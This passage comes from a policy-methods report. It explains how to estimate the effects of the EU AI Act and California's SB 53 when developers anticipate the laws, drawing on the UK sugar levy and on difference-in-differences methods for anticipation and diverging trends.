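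Piccininni and colleagues give an example in which implementation has no effect. Some regions have received defective cars, and the authorities decide to seize them, which takes two days. Drivers stop using the cars as soon as they hear of the decision. On the first day, regions with and without the cars both average 10 accidents. The next day, when the authorities seize the cars, both average 8, because news of the earlier accidents has made people drive more carefully. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero, which is correct for the seizure, since nobody was still driving the cars. But without the decision, the affected regions would have averaged 12 accidents that day, so the decision prevented an average of four in each.

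An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of the decision can treat the announcement as the start of the policy and use a baseline from before the announcement.

### What a late start would miss in the UK's sugar levy

A lot can happen between the announcement of a law and the date it applies, as the UK's Soft Drinks Industry Levy shows. The government announced the levy on March 16, 2016, and applied it from April 6, 2018, deliberately giving manufacturers two years to change their recipes. Manufacturers and importers pay 24 pence a liter on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters, 18 pence on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less. Pure fruit juice, drinks that are at least 75% milk, and drinks from small producers are exempt.

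Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked the drinks on sale on three supermarkets' websites. Before the announcement, 51.7% of the drinks that the levy could affect had more than 5 grams of sugar. The researchers projected the trend from before the announcement and measured how far the actual share departed from it, in percentage points:

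| Date | Drinks the levy could affect | Exempt juice and milk drinks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days after the announcement | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| 50 days before application | −19.5 | −5.8 |
| 50 days after application | −30.7 | −6.9 |
| February 2019 | −33.8 | −7.9 |

An evaluator who took the baseline from 50 days before the levy applied would have missed 19.5 of the 33.8 points, or 58%. One who checked 50 days after the announcement would have found no change, because new recipes take time and the government didn't confirm the levy's rates until February 2017. The 33.8-point estimate may be too high, since sugary drinks also became less common in the exempt group. Subtracting that change leaves about 26 points.

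These figures give an obscure drink as much weight as a bestseller. Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp (2023), in *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?*, avoided this by using weekly sales from about 45,000 outlets. Brands changed their recipes at different times, so the researchers could compare brands that had already changed with those that would change later. Two months after a change, the calories sold under a brand were just over 50% lower than they would otherwise have been, while the volume sold hardly changed.

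Dickson and colleagues estimated that the levy cut consumption of the 100 leading brands by 6.1 billion calories a week. About 84% of the cut, or 5.1 billion calories, came from new recipes that manufacturers introduced between the announcement and the application date. The rest came from higher prices, which led people to buy less full-sugar cola after April 2018. Evaluators who started that month would have found only the effect of higher prices and might have concluded that the levy worked mainly by raising them. Kemp, a co-author, works for AG Barr, the drinks manufacturer that provided the data.

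### The same levy, with the opposite error

Household purchases showed a different pattern. In *Anticipatory changes in British household purchases of soft drinks*, Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2020) studied groceries that a panel of British households scanned at home, using toiletry purchases as a comparison. Just before the levy applied, sugar from drinks in the lower tax band was 38% below its projected trend, and sugar from untaxed drinks was 69% above it. This fits the evidence that manufacturers moved drinks just under the threshold. But total sugar from soft drinks was 5.3 grams per household per week, or 1.7%, higher than projected. Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Correction* that the original version of the study reported no significant change in the total because of a weighting error.

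The team then added another year of data and made three comparisons. Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, report these changes in the sugar that households bought in all soft drinks:

| Comparison | Change per household per week |
|---|---|
| Two years after the announcement, against the trend before it | +4.6 g |
| One year after application, against the trend before application | −12.9 g |
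| One year after application, against the trend before the announcement | −8.0 g |

By this measure, an evaluation that started in April 2018 would have overstated the levy's effect by about 60% instead of missing most of it. The −12.9 figure is also harder to interpret than the others. According to the paper's text, the trend behind it comes from the four years before the levy applied, but the results table gives a period that begins only in March 2016, when manufacturers were already responding.

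The two groups of researchers therefore disagree about whether the levy had reduced sugar consumption by the time it applied. Their data cover different purchases, since the household panel leaves out drinks that people consume on the go. Drinks sold for immediate consumption made up 41% of consumer spending on soft drinks in 2019. Their different counterfactuals probably matter more. The amount of sugar that households bought in the most sugary drinks was already falling before the announcement, and Rogers and colleagues assume it would have kept falling at the same pace. Dickson and colleagues attribute the recipe changes after the announcement to the levy.

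The evidence from recipes is stronger. The major brands that changed their recipes moved to just below 5 grams of sugar, which is hard to explain by changing tastes alone. It is less clear how much total sugar consumption would have fallen anyway.

March 2016 may be too late a cut-off. Public Health England had recommended a tax in October 2015, and Rogers and colleagues suggest that some manufacturers may have cut sugar before the announcement because they feared a tax. If so, the projected trend already contains part of the levy's effect, and the 8-gram reduction is an underestimate.

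Despite these disagreements, the levy is much easier to evaluate than an AI law. The government announced it on a single day, while the AI Act's duties on models took shape over more than two years. Manufacturers also print sugar content on their labels, so a cluster of drinks just below 5 grams is easy to see. The AI Act has a threshold too, at 10^25 operations, but few models are near it and developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used. Exempt drinks are also sold alongside taxed ones, whereas no leading developer is exempt from the AI Act in a comparable way.

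### Baselines with and without the statute

Government agencies face a similar choice when they write detailed rules under a statute that may already have changed people's behavior. U.S. agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on estimating a rule's costs and benefits. An agency estimates the combined effects of the statute and the rule if it leaves the statute out of the baseline, and only what the rule adds if it includes the statute.

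Suppose a statute requires outside tests in general terms and raises the share of firms that commission them from 20% to 50%. A later rule specifies the tests, and the share rises to 80%. If nothing else changes, the effect is 60 points against a baseline that excludes the statute and 30 points against one that includes it.

The 2003 version of the circular told agencies to use a pre-statute baseline when much of a rule restates what the statute requires. If an agency could separate out its own choices, it could add a second analysis of them, using a baseline that included the statute. OMB's April 2023 draft revision kept the pre-statute baseline as the general approach for an agency's first rule under a new statute, but let agencies use only the baseline that includes the statute when a rule mostly restates the statute or involves little agency discretion.

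Kristin Hickman, a law professor who had advised the head of the White House office that reviews regulations, objected to this change in *OMB Should Not Accommodate Treasury/IRS's Dubious Baseline Preferences*. She suspected that OMB had given in to the Treasury Department and its tax agency, the IRS. OMB had not explained the change, and she acknowledges that she was guessing at its motive. The Treasury and the IRS hold that the effects of most tax regulations come from the tax statutes. With the statutes in the baseline, far fewer tax regulations would have effects large enough to require White House review. The Treasury and the IRS had submitted 97 regulatory actions for review in the five years since a 2018 agreement ended most of their exemption, compared with 56 in the nearly 40 years before it. Hickman argues that tax regulations contain many choices of the agency's own, so their effects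 do not come from the statutes alone.

OMB issued the final version of Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the final version renamed the two options "without-statute" and "with-statute" baselines and still let agencies use either. It also advised agencies to start their estimates in the year a rule begins to have effects, which can be well before the rule applies if firms prepare early. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the one from 2003.

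Evaluators of the EU's Code of Practice face the same choice. If they include the AI Act in the baseline, they estimate what the Code added to duties companies would have had anyway. Otherwise, they estimate the combined effect of the Act and the Code. As in the tax dispute, the people choosing may have a stake in the result. A regulator that wants its guidance to look cheap could include the Act, while a company that wants European regulation to look expensive could leave it out and count the cost of tests it had already run for years. An evaluation should therefore state which laws its baseline includes.

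### Five cut-offs for the AI Act

The table below applies five possible cut-off dates to the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and the last column shows how many of those companies had published a framework or a draft of one by each date. This is a rough measure of the Act's influence, because the Code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, not to publish them in full.

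| "Before" ends at | What an evaluator can estimate | What the estimate misses | What else happened before the next cut-off | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, Apr 21, 2021 | The effect of the whole legislative process | Preparation for rules that the Commission had signaled earlier | Release of ChatGPT, White House commitments, Anthropic's framework | 0 |
| Political agreement, Dec 8, 2023 | The effect of a law that was very likely to pass | Changes companies made while negotiators debated the model duties | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, introduction of SB 1047 | 1 |
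| Adoption, May 21, 2024 | The effect of the final law, including preparation for it | Preparation that began before the vote | Seoul commitments, veto of SB 1047, AI Pact, Code of Practice | 3 |
| Application, Aug 2, 2025 | The effect of binding duties and later enforcement | Nearly all preparation | SB 53, signing of the RAISE Act | 12 |
| Enforcement, Aug 2, 2026 | The effect of the Commission's power to investigate and fine | Preparation and the first year of compliance | Joint Commitment (by December 2026) | 12 |

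None of these estimates is reliable until the evaluator has accounted for the other events. For instance, 11 of the 12 companies published their first framework after the political agreement, but most had also promised in Seoul to publish one. If the cut-off is the date the Act's duties began to apply, the number of these companies with a framework doesn't rise after it. That fairly answers whether binding duties led any of them to publish a first framework, but not whether the Act had influenced them earlier.

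Adoption is the least useful of the five dates for frontier models, because it came only five months after the political agreement and coincided with the Seoul commitments. Enforcement has a similar problem as a cut-off, because six of the largest developers signed the Joint Commitment eight weeks later. The proposal date is a sensible starting point for the high-risk duties, but not for the model duties, which came later.

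For the model duties, a reasonable main baseline is spring 2023, just before the European Parliament backed rules for foundation models. Some developers may have expected duties earlier, since the member states had agreed on some by the end of 2022. But none of the 12 companies had published a framework by spring 2023, so a somewhat earlier date would give the same count. The evaluator can repeat the comparison from December 2023 and from just before August 2025. Similar results would mean that the choice of date hardly matters for that practice. Otherwise, the evaluator learns how much of the change depends on why companies acted early.

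### The cost of going back too far

An earlier cut-off captures more of the anticipation, but also more changes unrelated to the law. In the levy study, Rogers and colleagues found that purchases of bottled water were 15.7% below the trend from before the announcement. They could not think of how a sugar levy would cause this, and suspected *Blue Planet 2*, a nature documentary broadcast in late 2017 that made viewers worry about plastic. For an AI law, such events are more frequent and harder to rule out. If the cut-off were in 2021, the period after it would include the release of ChatGPT, the White House commitments and several generations of more capable models, any of which could have led developers to test more.

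Projections also become less reliable as they get longer. Rogers and colleagues found that projected household purchases of drinks in the lower tax band fell below zero shortly before the end of the study, so they had to use the last week with a positive projection instead. A similar projection for AI could easily put the share of developers running a test above 100%.

Good data may not go back far enough. The household panel began recording drinks bought on the go only in mid-2015, too late to establish a trend before the announcement, so the researchers had to leave those purchases out. Some AI developers are also too new, such as xAI and Mistral AI, which were both founded in 2023 and so have no conduct from 2021 to compare with. A developer that didn't test in 2021 whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon may not have been careless, since models of that time could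 do far less.

The cut-off for measuring a law's full effect should be the last date before developers could reasonably have expected the law. Earlier measurements still help establish a trend, but moving the cut-off further back captures no more of the law's effect. If the announcement date is uncertain, reporting results for the earliest and latest plausible dates is better than choosing a much earlier date to be safe.

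### When a deadline moves after firms have prepared

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, in most cases to December 2027, six days before they were due to apply. Moving the baseline to just before the new deadline can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose the government in the invented case postpones its requirement just before it is due to apply, when 70% of the covered firms commission outside tests. Some firms then stop testing to save money, and the share falls to 50%. A year after the requirement finally applies, the share is 80%. A before-and-after comparison shows a rise of 30 points if it starts just before the new deadline, but only 10 if it starts just before the original one. The other 20 points are testing that firms had dropped because of the delay, so the larger figure credits the law with reversing a decline that its own postponement caused. If the foreign firms have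 stayed at 35%, the law's full effect is still 45 points.

An evaluator should therefore keep the baseline from before the original announcement and treat the postponement as a separate event. For the high-risk duties, the delay could have affected companies from November 2025, when the Commission proposed it. Measurements taken just before that proposal, in August 2026 and just before the new deadline would show whether companies stopped preparing and whether they undid work they had finished.

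They would also help show what companies do when an expected duty doesn't arrive, which determines whether a late baseline correctly measures the effect of implementation. Rogers and colleagues observed that repealing the sugar levy might not reverse the changes that came before it. If companies keep most of the practices they had prepared for August 2026, they would probably also have kept many of them after a cancellation. But this is only a partial test, because companies still expect the high-risk duties to apply and may keep their new practices for that reason.

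The delay may also change how companies prepare for later deadlines. Those that were ready for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors saved. If they wait longer next time, there will be less anticipation before December 2027 than before the original deadline, and an evaluator who assumes the same amount would overestimate it.

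## Estimating the effect when developers saw the law coming

In the invented case, an evaluator who takes the baseline from just before the law applied finds an effect of 10 percentage points, when the true effect may be 45. Economists have developed several ways to correct such an estimate. Each replaces the assumption that nobody reacted early with another, such as one about when firms began to react or how strongly they responded. All of them aim to estimate what Piccininni and colleagues call the effect of the decision, which is the law's full effect, including any changes firms made to prepare for it.

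### Moving the baseline back

The simplest correction is to assume that no firm reacted more than a certain number of periods ahead, and to take the baseline from before then. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes this as backing up the analysis far enough in time. If δ is the number of periods and the law first applies in period g, an ordinary study takes its baseline from period g − 1, while the corrected study takes it from period g − 1 − δ:

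Effect in period t = (change in the covered firms' average since period g − 1 − δ) − (change in the comparison firms' average since the same period)

Suppose the government in the invented case proposed its law almost three years before the law took effect, and that each year someone counted the firms that commission outside tests. The estimate for any baseline is then the final gap between the two groups (45 points) minus the gap at that baseline.

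| Baseline | δ | Covered firms | Foreign firms | Gap | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before application | 0 | 70% | 35% | 35 | 10 |
| One year earlier | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20 | 25 |
| Two years earlier | 2 | 30% | 25% | 5 | 40 |
| Three years earlier, before the proposal | 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 45 |

If δ is too short, the baseline still contains some of the early response. An evaluator who assumes that firms prepared for only one year estimates an effect of 25 points and misses the other 20. One check is to lengthen δ until the estimate stops changing. Here that happens at three years, if the gap was also zero before that.

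Sant'Anna (2025), in *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences*, explains that a longer window requires a stronger assumption, which is that the two groups follow parallel trends during the anticipation window as well as after the law applies. That assumption fails in the version of the invented case where an accident caused the early rise. The estimate would settle at 45 points in that version too, so a stable estimate doesn't show that the evaluator has found the right window.

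Sant'Anna illustrates the method with simulated data on wives' work before and after their husbands' deaths. When the wives in one group start changing their work two years before the death, a baseline from the year before the death gives the wrong effect for every later year. A baseline from three years before the death corrects the error, but only because the simulated trends are parallel. Sant'Anna warns that when both assumptions fail, things can "look good but be very bad."

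The formula also treats δ as known. For an AI law, the announcement date sets an upper limit on δ, but the right value probably differs between practices, so a single δ for every practice and company would be hard to defend. A company can write a safety framework in months, whereas protecting model weights against a foreign government could take years, so work on security may start much earlier.

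### Modeling what firms expected

Another approach is to include expectations in the calculation. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, start from a forward-looking regression, an equation in which this year's outcome depends on this year's law and on the laws that people expect in later years:

yₜ = λ₀dₜ + λ₁Eₜ[dₜ₊₁] + λ₂Eₜ[dₜ₊₂] + … + eₜ

Here yₜ is the outcome in year t, and dₜ is 1 if the law applies that year and 0 if it doesn't. Eₜ[dₜ₊₁] is what people in year t expect about whether the law will apply the following year, eₜ stands for all other influences, and each λ measures how strongly people respond to the law in a particular year.

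Malani and Reif use this equation to separate a law's effect after it applies from its effect before. Once a permanent law applies, people respond to its being in force this year and in every later year, so its effect is λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ + … One year before the law applies, they respond only to the later years, so λ₀ drops out. Two years before, λ₁ drops out as well.

In the invented case, suppose that firms were certain of the law as soon as it was proposed and that the foreign firms show what would have happened without it. The gaps of 5, 20, 35 and 45 points then give λ₀ = 10, λ₁ = 15, λ₂ = 15 and λ₃ = 5. A law that everyone expected to lapse after a year would have raised testing by only λ₀ (10 points). An evaluator who ignored expectations and compared the final gap with the average of the four earlier gaps (15 points) would estimate an effect of 30 points.

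Researchers can't estimate infinitely many λs from real data, and they don't observe what people expected. Malani and Reif discuss two ways to handle these problems. The first includes only a few years of anticipation and assumes that people correctly foresaw what would happen. It misses any earlier reaction, much like a δ that is too short.

The second assumes that the response shrinks at a constant rate for each year further into the future, so that λⱼ = bθʲ, where b is the response to this year's law and θ is between 0 and 1. The total effect after adoption is then b/(1 − θ), and the equation reduces to

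yₜ = θyₜ₊₁ + bdₜ + error

This works because next year's outcome already reflects what people expect for the years after it. But it also reflects chance events, which distort the estimate, so the method uses outcomes from still later years to isolate the part that comes from expectations.

Malani and Reif applied both methods to American laws that cap punitive damages, the money a court can award to punish a defendant. Nineteen states adopted such caps between 1980 and 2001. The caps reduced doctors' legal risks, and the number of doctors in high-risk specialties began to rise before the caps took effect. Malani and Reif estimated that a cap raised the number of doctors by 1.1% when they ignored anticipation, 1.5% when they included four years of it, and up to 2.6% when they used the constant-rate model. For the highest estimate, b is 0.7% and θ is 0.735, so the effect after adoption is 0.7/(1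 − 0.735), or about 2.6%. Multiplying by θ gives an effect of 1.9% one year before adoption, and multiplying again gives 1.4% two years before.

These estimates are less certain than the range of 1.5% to 2.6% suggests. When Malani and Reif used earlier outcomes instead of later ones to isolate expectations, the constant-rate model gave only 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. They prefer later outcomes, which remain valid in some situations where earlier ones don't. The differences between their main estimates could also be due to chance.

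More importantly, an early rise may mean that conduct influenced the law, rather than that the law influenced conduct. Malani and Reif offer no test that can distinguish the two, and argue instead from the history of the caps. Most of the caps applied to every industry, and doctors' lobbyists had concentrated on other reforms. The campaign for caps in the 1990s drew on cases such as a large award against McDonald's over spilled coffee. If states had adopted the caps to stop doctors from leaving, the number of doctors should have been falling beforehand, but it was rising. Doctors could also have seen the laws coming. In the four years before Pennsylvania adopted its cap in 1997, two of the state's newspapers published 84 articles mentioning tort reform.

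For AI laws, this argument is much weaker, because lawmakers borrowed heavily from what leading developers already did. Developers had enough information to anticipate the laws, but that doesn't show that they changed their behavior in response. An evaluator who counts the whole early rise as anticipation may credit the law with practices that lawmakers copied from developers.

The method also needs many years of data. With fewer than four years of data before and after adoption, Malani and Reif's estimates from the first model lost statistical significance, and with fewer than three years, all of their estimates did. The European duties on general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so four years of data after application won't exist until August 2029. In the meantime, evaluators could follow another of Malani and Reif's suggestions and ask people what they expect. For example,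 a yearly survey could ask developers' compliance staff how likely each pending law is to pass. If they answered candidly, this would replace the least certain part of the model with data.

### Putting limits on the effect

An evaluator who doesn't know how much firms anticipated the law may still be able to set an upper limit on it. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (Gong, 2022) shows how to turn such limits into a range for the law's effect.

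Let μ be the true effect and β the difference-in-differences estimate with a baseline from just before the law applies. A share p of the covered firms expects the law, and by then this expectation has changed their outcome by τ on average. The other covered firms have not reacted, so the average for the whole group has moved by p times τ. Since the estimate subtracts the baseline, it subtracts this early change too:

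β = μ − pτ

This formula takes the one from Piccininni and colleagues and splits the anticipatory effect into the share of firms that expected the law and the size of their reaction. Neither is observable, so Gong limits both. The share, p, can be no larger than a number p̄ that the evaluator chooses. The early reaction, τ, can be no larger than the law's own effect, μ (|τ| ≤ |μ|), because people have little reason to respond more strongly to a possible law than to one already in effect.

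Together, these assumptions mean that pτ lies between −p̄|μ| and p̄|μ|. If β is positive and p̄ is below 1, μ must be positive as well, since the early reaction is too small to reverse the sign. It follows that

μ(1 − p̄) ≤ β ≤ μ(1 + p̄)

and dividing gives the range for the true effect:

β/(1 + p̄) ≤ μ ≤ β/(1 − p̄)

The upper end is for firms that moved early in the direction the law requires, which makes the estimate too small. The lower end is for firms that moved the other way, for example by cutting back on tests before the law applied. If the evaluator knows the direction, only one side of the range remains. For the estimate of 10 points in the invented case, the ranges are:

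| Largest share of firms that expected the law (p̄) | Direction unknown | Early change in the law's direction | Early change in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 to 13.3 | 10 to 13.3 | 8 to 10 |
| 0.75 | 5.7 to 40 | 10 to 40 | 5.7 to 10 |
| 1 | 5 or more | 10 or more | 5 to 10 |

When p̄ is 1, the formula divides by zero, so there is no upper limit. Every firm might have completed almost its whole response before the law applied, so an estimate of 10 points would be compatible with any larger true effect.

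An evaluator can easily choose p̄ too low. In the version of the invented case where the true effect is 45 points, a p̄ of 0.75 gives an upper limit of 40, which is below the true effect. The evaluator might have thought 0.75 generous, because the law caused only 35 of the 100 covered firms to start testing early. But if p counts only those 35 firms, the early reaction is 100 points, because each of them went from no tests to tests. That breaks the rule that the early reaction can't exceed the average effect of 45. To satisfy the rule, p has to count every firm that expected the law, including those that hadn't yet acted. If all 100 firms expected it, p is 1 and τ is 35, and both of Gong's assumptions hold.

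By this count, p̄ should be close to 1 for frontier AI, because nearly all leading developers probably saw the AI Act coming. If so, the method can give a minimum effect but no maximum.

Gong's formula fails when the estimate is zero. That is the case for published frameworks among the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues rated, if the baseline comes from just before the Act's duties on models applied. The formula then gives an effect of exactly zero if p̄ is 0.99, but allows any effect if p̄ is 1. The result is of little use because it depends on whether 99% or 100% of developers saw the law coming.

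The early reaction can also exceed the assumed limit on its size. Suppose the firms in the invented case bring 15 product launches forward to the last quarter before the law applies. Two quarters after it applies, they are back to their usual 40 launches, so the law's effect is zero by then, but the early reaction was 15. Comparing those two quarters shows a fall of 15 launches. Even with a p̄ of 1, the smallest fall in the estimated range is 7.5, so the range excludes the correct answer of zero.

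Firms that the law doesn't cover may also change their behavior early if they wrongly believe it will cover them. Gong extends the method by assuming that, in either group, a fraction ε of the firms that expect to hear from the regulator are wrong about their status. If early changes go in the law's direction, the true effect then lies between β/(1 + p̄ε) and β/(1 − p̄(1 − ε)). With an estimate of 10 points, a p̄ of 0.75 and an ε of 0.2, the range is 8.7 to 25 points. The original estimate is no longer the minimum, because early tests by mistaken firms in the comparison group can make the law's effect look larger than it is. This is a realistic risk for laws with size thresholds, since a growing developer may prepare for duties that turn out not to apply to it.

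Gong applied the basic method to an early retirement program for teachers in Illinois in the 1990s. An earlier study had compared schools with different numbers of experienced teachers and found that the program did not harm students' test scores, and that some scores rose. But teachers who expected to retire early may have put in less effort beforehand. If that lowered scores just before the program, the later improvement would look larger than it was. Gong used the share of teachers with at least 15 years of experience as p̄. For reading scores across all grades, the estimated gain of 0.009 became a range of 0.006 to 0.009, and Gong concludes that the original estimates could be too high by up to about 30%. The gain in eighth-grade reading remained statistically significant until p̄ reached 0.70 to 0.75.

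An evaluator of an AI law can likewise state how much anticipation would overturn a finding. Gong also offers a shortcut for cases where the early change goes against the law's direction. In those cases, an estimate more than 3.3 times its standard error stays significant at the usual 95% level no matter how many firms anticipated the law.

### When the trends may not be parallel

Gong's method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Researchers usually check this by testing whether the groups moved together beforehand. Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* used simulations based on the designs of 12 published economics papers to measure how well such tests work. The tests often missed trends large enough to distort the results. In the worst case, a steady divergence that the test would catch only half the time caused an error larger than the paper's reported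 effect. Intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time contained it only 24% of the time.

If the law has no effect but the groups drift apart at a steady rate, a comparison before the law and an equally precise one after it are equally likely to detect the drift. A drift that the test detects half the time before the law will therefore produce a false effect half the time afterward, although a standard test should do so only 5% of the time.

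By chance, the divergence in the earlier period doesn't show up in some samples, so they pass the test. In most of the designs Roth examined, the average error was larger in the samples that passed. An AI study with few developers and few years of data would probably pass easily, so passing would be very weak evidence that the trends were parallel.

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) replaces the test with a sensitivity analysis of how far the trends would have to diverge to change the conclusion. Let D be the largest amount by which the gap between the groups changed in any one period before the law. The researcher assumes that without the law, the gap would have changed by no more than M̄ times D in the first period afterward. Ignoring statistical noise, if the estimate for that period is β, the effect lies between β − M̄D and β + M̄D. The breakdown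 value is the largest M̄ at which this range excludes zero.

For example, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) uses this method to check its estimates of how AI search affected activity on Reddit. The result for daily comments breaks down at an M̄ of 0.30, and the result for the number of commenters breaks down at 0.50. Both results therefore hold only if the trends diverged much less after the change than they had at some point before it.

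Rambachan and Roth assume that the law has no effect before it applies, so their method treats anticipation as a sign of diverging trends. The more firms prepare for the law, the wider the range of effects it gives. In the invented case, the gap grew by 5 points in the first year after the proposal and by 15 in each of the next two, so D is 15. With a baseline from just before application and an M̄ of 1, the estimated effect lies between −5 and 25 points. That range includes zero but not the true effect of 45.

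Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for trends that change smoothly. Its strictest form extends the earlier trend in a straight line, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains. If the gap in the invented case had kept growing by 15 points a year, it would have reached 50 points one year after the law applied. It reached 45, so the estimate would be that the law reduced testing by 5 points, when it actually raised testing by 45.

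*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can choose how much weight to give each period before the law. An evaluator could limit the distortion from developers' early changes by giving most of the weight to years before anyone expected the law.

### Anticipation and diverging trends together

Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, deals with both problems at once, using this relationship:

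True effect = estimate + anticipatory effect − divergence in trends after the baseline

The formula reproduces all three answers given so far for the invented case, each from the same estimate of 10 points. If the early rise was anticipation and the trends were otherwise parallel, the effect is 10 + 35 − 0, or 45 points. If an accident caused the rise and testing would have stayed at 70% without the law, the effect is 10 + 0 − 0, or 10 points. If testing would have drifted back to 50% after the accident, the divergence is −20 and the effect is 10 + 0 + 20, or 30 points.

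Data from before the law applied can't show which of these is right, but the announcement date can help. Before the announcement, developers had no law to anticipate, so any change in the gap must come from the trends. Fenaroli assumes that the trends diverged no faster between announcement and application than they had before the announcement, and attributes the rest of the change in the gap to anticipation.

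Suppose that in the invented case, the gap never changed by more than 5 points in a year before the proposal, then grew by 5, 15 and 15 points over the next three years. If trends account for anything from −5 to 5 points each year, anticipation accounts for 0 to 10 points in the first year and 10 to 20 in each of the other two. That makes a total of 20 to 50, and adding it to the estimate of 10 gives 30 to 60. If the trends could diverge by another 5 points in either direction after the law applies, the range widens to between 25 and 65.

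This range is wide, but it contains 45 and excludes zero. It also excludes 10, which would be the right answer if the accident had caused the rise. An accident can change a trend far more than anything in the earlier data did, and no statistical method can rule one out.

Fenaroli tested the approach on Medicare Part D, which added prescription drug coverage to the American public health insurance program for older people. Congress passed it in late 2003, and coverage began in January 2006. Some people may have put off filling prescriptions until then, which would lower spending beforehand and make the program's effect look too large. Fenaroli compared people aged 65 to 70 with people aged 60 to 64. Assuming no anticipation, the finding that the program raised drug spending in 2006 had a breakdown value of about 1.97. Allowing for a plausible amount of anticipation lowered that value to between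 about 1 and 1.6.

AI laws rarely have such a clear announcement. They are more like Fenaroli's other example, a reform of school funding in New York City that followed years of litigation. Private schools could have seen the reform coming at almost any point, so Fenaroli reported results for a range of assumptions about how much they anticipated it, rather than estimating the amount. Fenaroli concluded that the reform had not closed many nearby private schools. The breakdown value for that conclusion was about 1.3 without anticipation, but only about 0.52 if the early effect could be as large as 30% of the full one. An evaluator of the AI Act's duties on models, which took shape between 2021 and 2023, would probably also have to report results for a range of assumptions.

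### What works with five to twelve developers

Most of these methods come from studies of hundreds or thousands of people, schools or firms, but an evaluation of a frontier AI law might cover between five and twelve developers. In a yes-or-no count of five developers, each one accounts for 20 percentage points, so an effect of 10 points cannot occur. With twelve, each accounts for about 8 points, so one manager's decision could produce most of a 10-point effect.

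The formulas can still be calculated, but the usual statements about statistical uncertainty don't hold. The confidence intervals proposed by Gong, and by Rambachan and Roth, rely on samples large enough for averages to behave predictably. Malani and Reif had data from dozens of states over many years and still couldn't distinguish their estimates from one another. Their regression is of little use here, and so are tests of earlier trends.

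Collecting more data from the same companies helps less than it seems to. Malani and Reif had 6,103 observations, but they calculated uncertainty by state because observations from one state tend to change together. Similarly, the 710 commitments that Zhu traced come from only seven developers, and one legal team may have rewritten dozens of them in a single week. The companies are not independent of one another either, because they made the same promises in Seoul, compete for the same customers and read each other's frameworks.

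Comparing only a few developers provides little evidence of a law's effect. Suppose a law covers four of five developers, and the one it leaves out improves least. If coverage were assigned at random, this would happen by chance one time in five, so no result could reach the usual standard of one in twenty. If a law leaves out two of twelve developers, there are 66 possible pairs, and the chance that the uncovered pair would be the two that improve least is about 1.5%. But lawmakers deliberately target the largest developers, which may differ from the others in ways that also affect how much they improve, so even a result of 1.5% is weak evidence that the law was the cause.

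One advantage of a small group is that an evaluator can study every member. The twelve developers are the whole population, so the evaluator can count how many changed instead of estimating it. Almost all the uncertainty is about what each developer would have done without the law, and contracts, drafts and interviews can provide evidence about that for each company.

Suppose two of twelve developers commissioned outside tests before anyone expected a law, and ten commission them a year after the law applies. Records show that three of the eight new ones started because of the law and two because customers insisted, while the evidence on the other three is unclear. The law then raised the number of developers commissioning tests by three to six, which is 25 to 50 percentage points. If one of the original two would have stopped testing without the law, the range becomes four to seven developers.

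This range has no confidence interval, and it depends on how the evaluator interprets the evidence. A developer that wants credit for acting voluntarily may play down the law's influence, while one that wants the law repealed may exaggerate it. Having two people classify the developers separately would at least show how many classifications depend on judgment.

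## A worked example with California's SB 53

SB 53 is a good test of these methods because it combines duties that the leading developers had already largely taken on with duties that almost none had. In the findings at the start of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

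### What the law requires, and of whom

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

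Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It also may not punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks.

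Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company. When they report on a new model, they must summarize the risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part. They must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this penalty.

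Exactly which companies the law covers is one of the choices California still faces in implementing it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, and names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same article states that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold. If so, the law would cover only developers that have started training a model that would reach it.

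The calculations below assume that the law covers those five and xAI. xAI is included because, two days before the law applied, it replaced its Risk Management Framework with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence" framework, a name close to the law's term.

### Which duties developers had already taken on

| Duty | Practice before Newsom signed the law | Public data |
|---|---|---|
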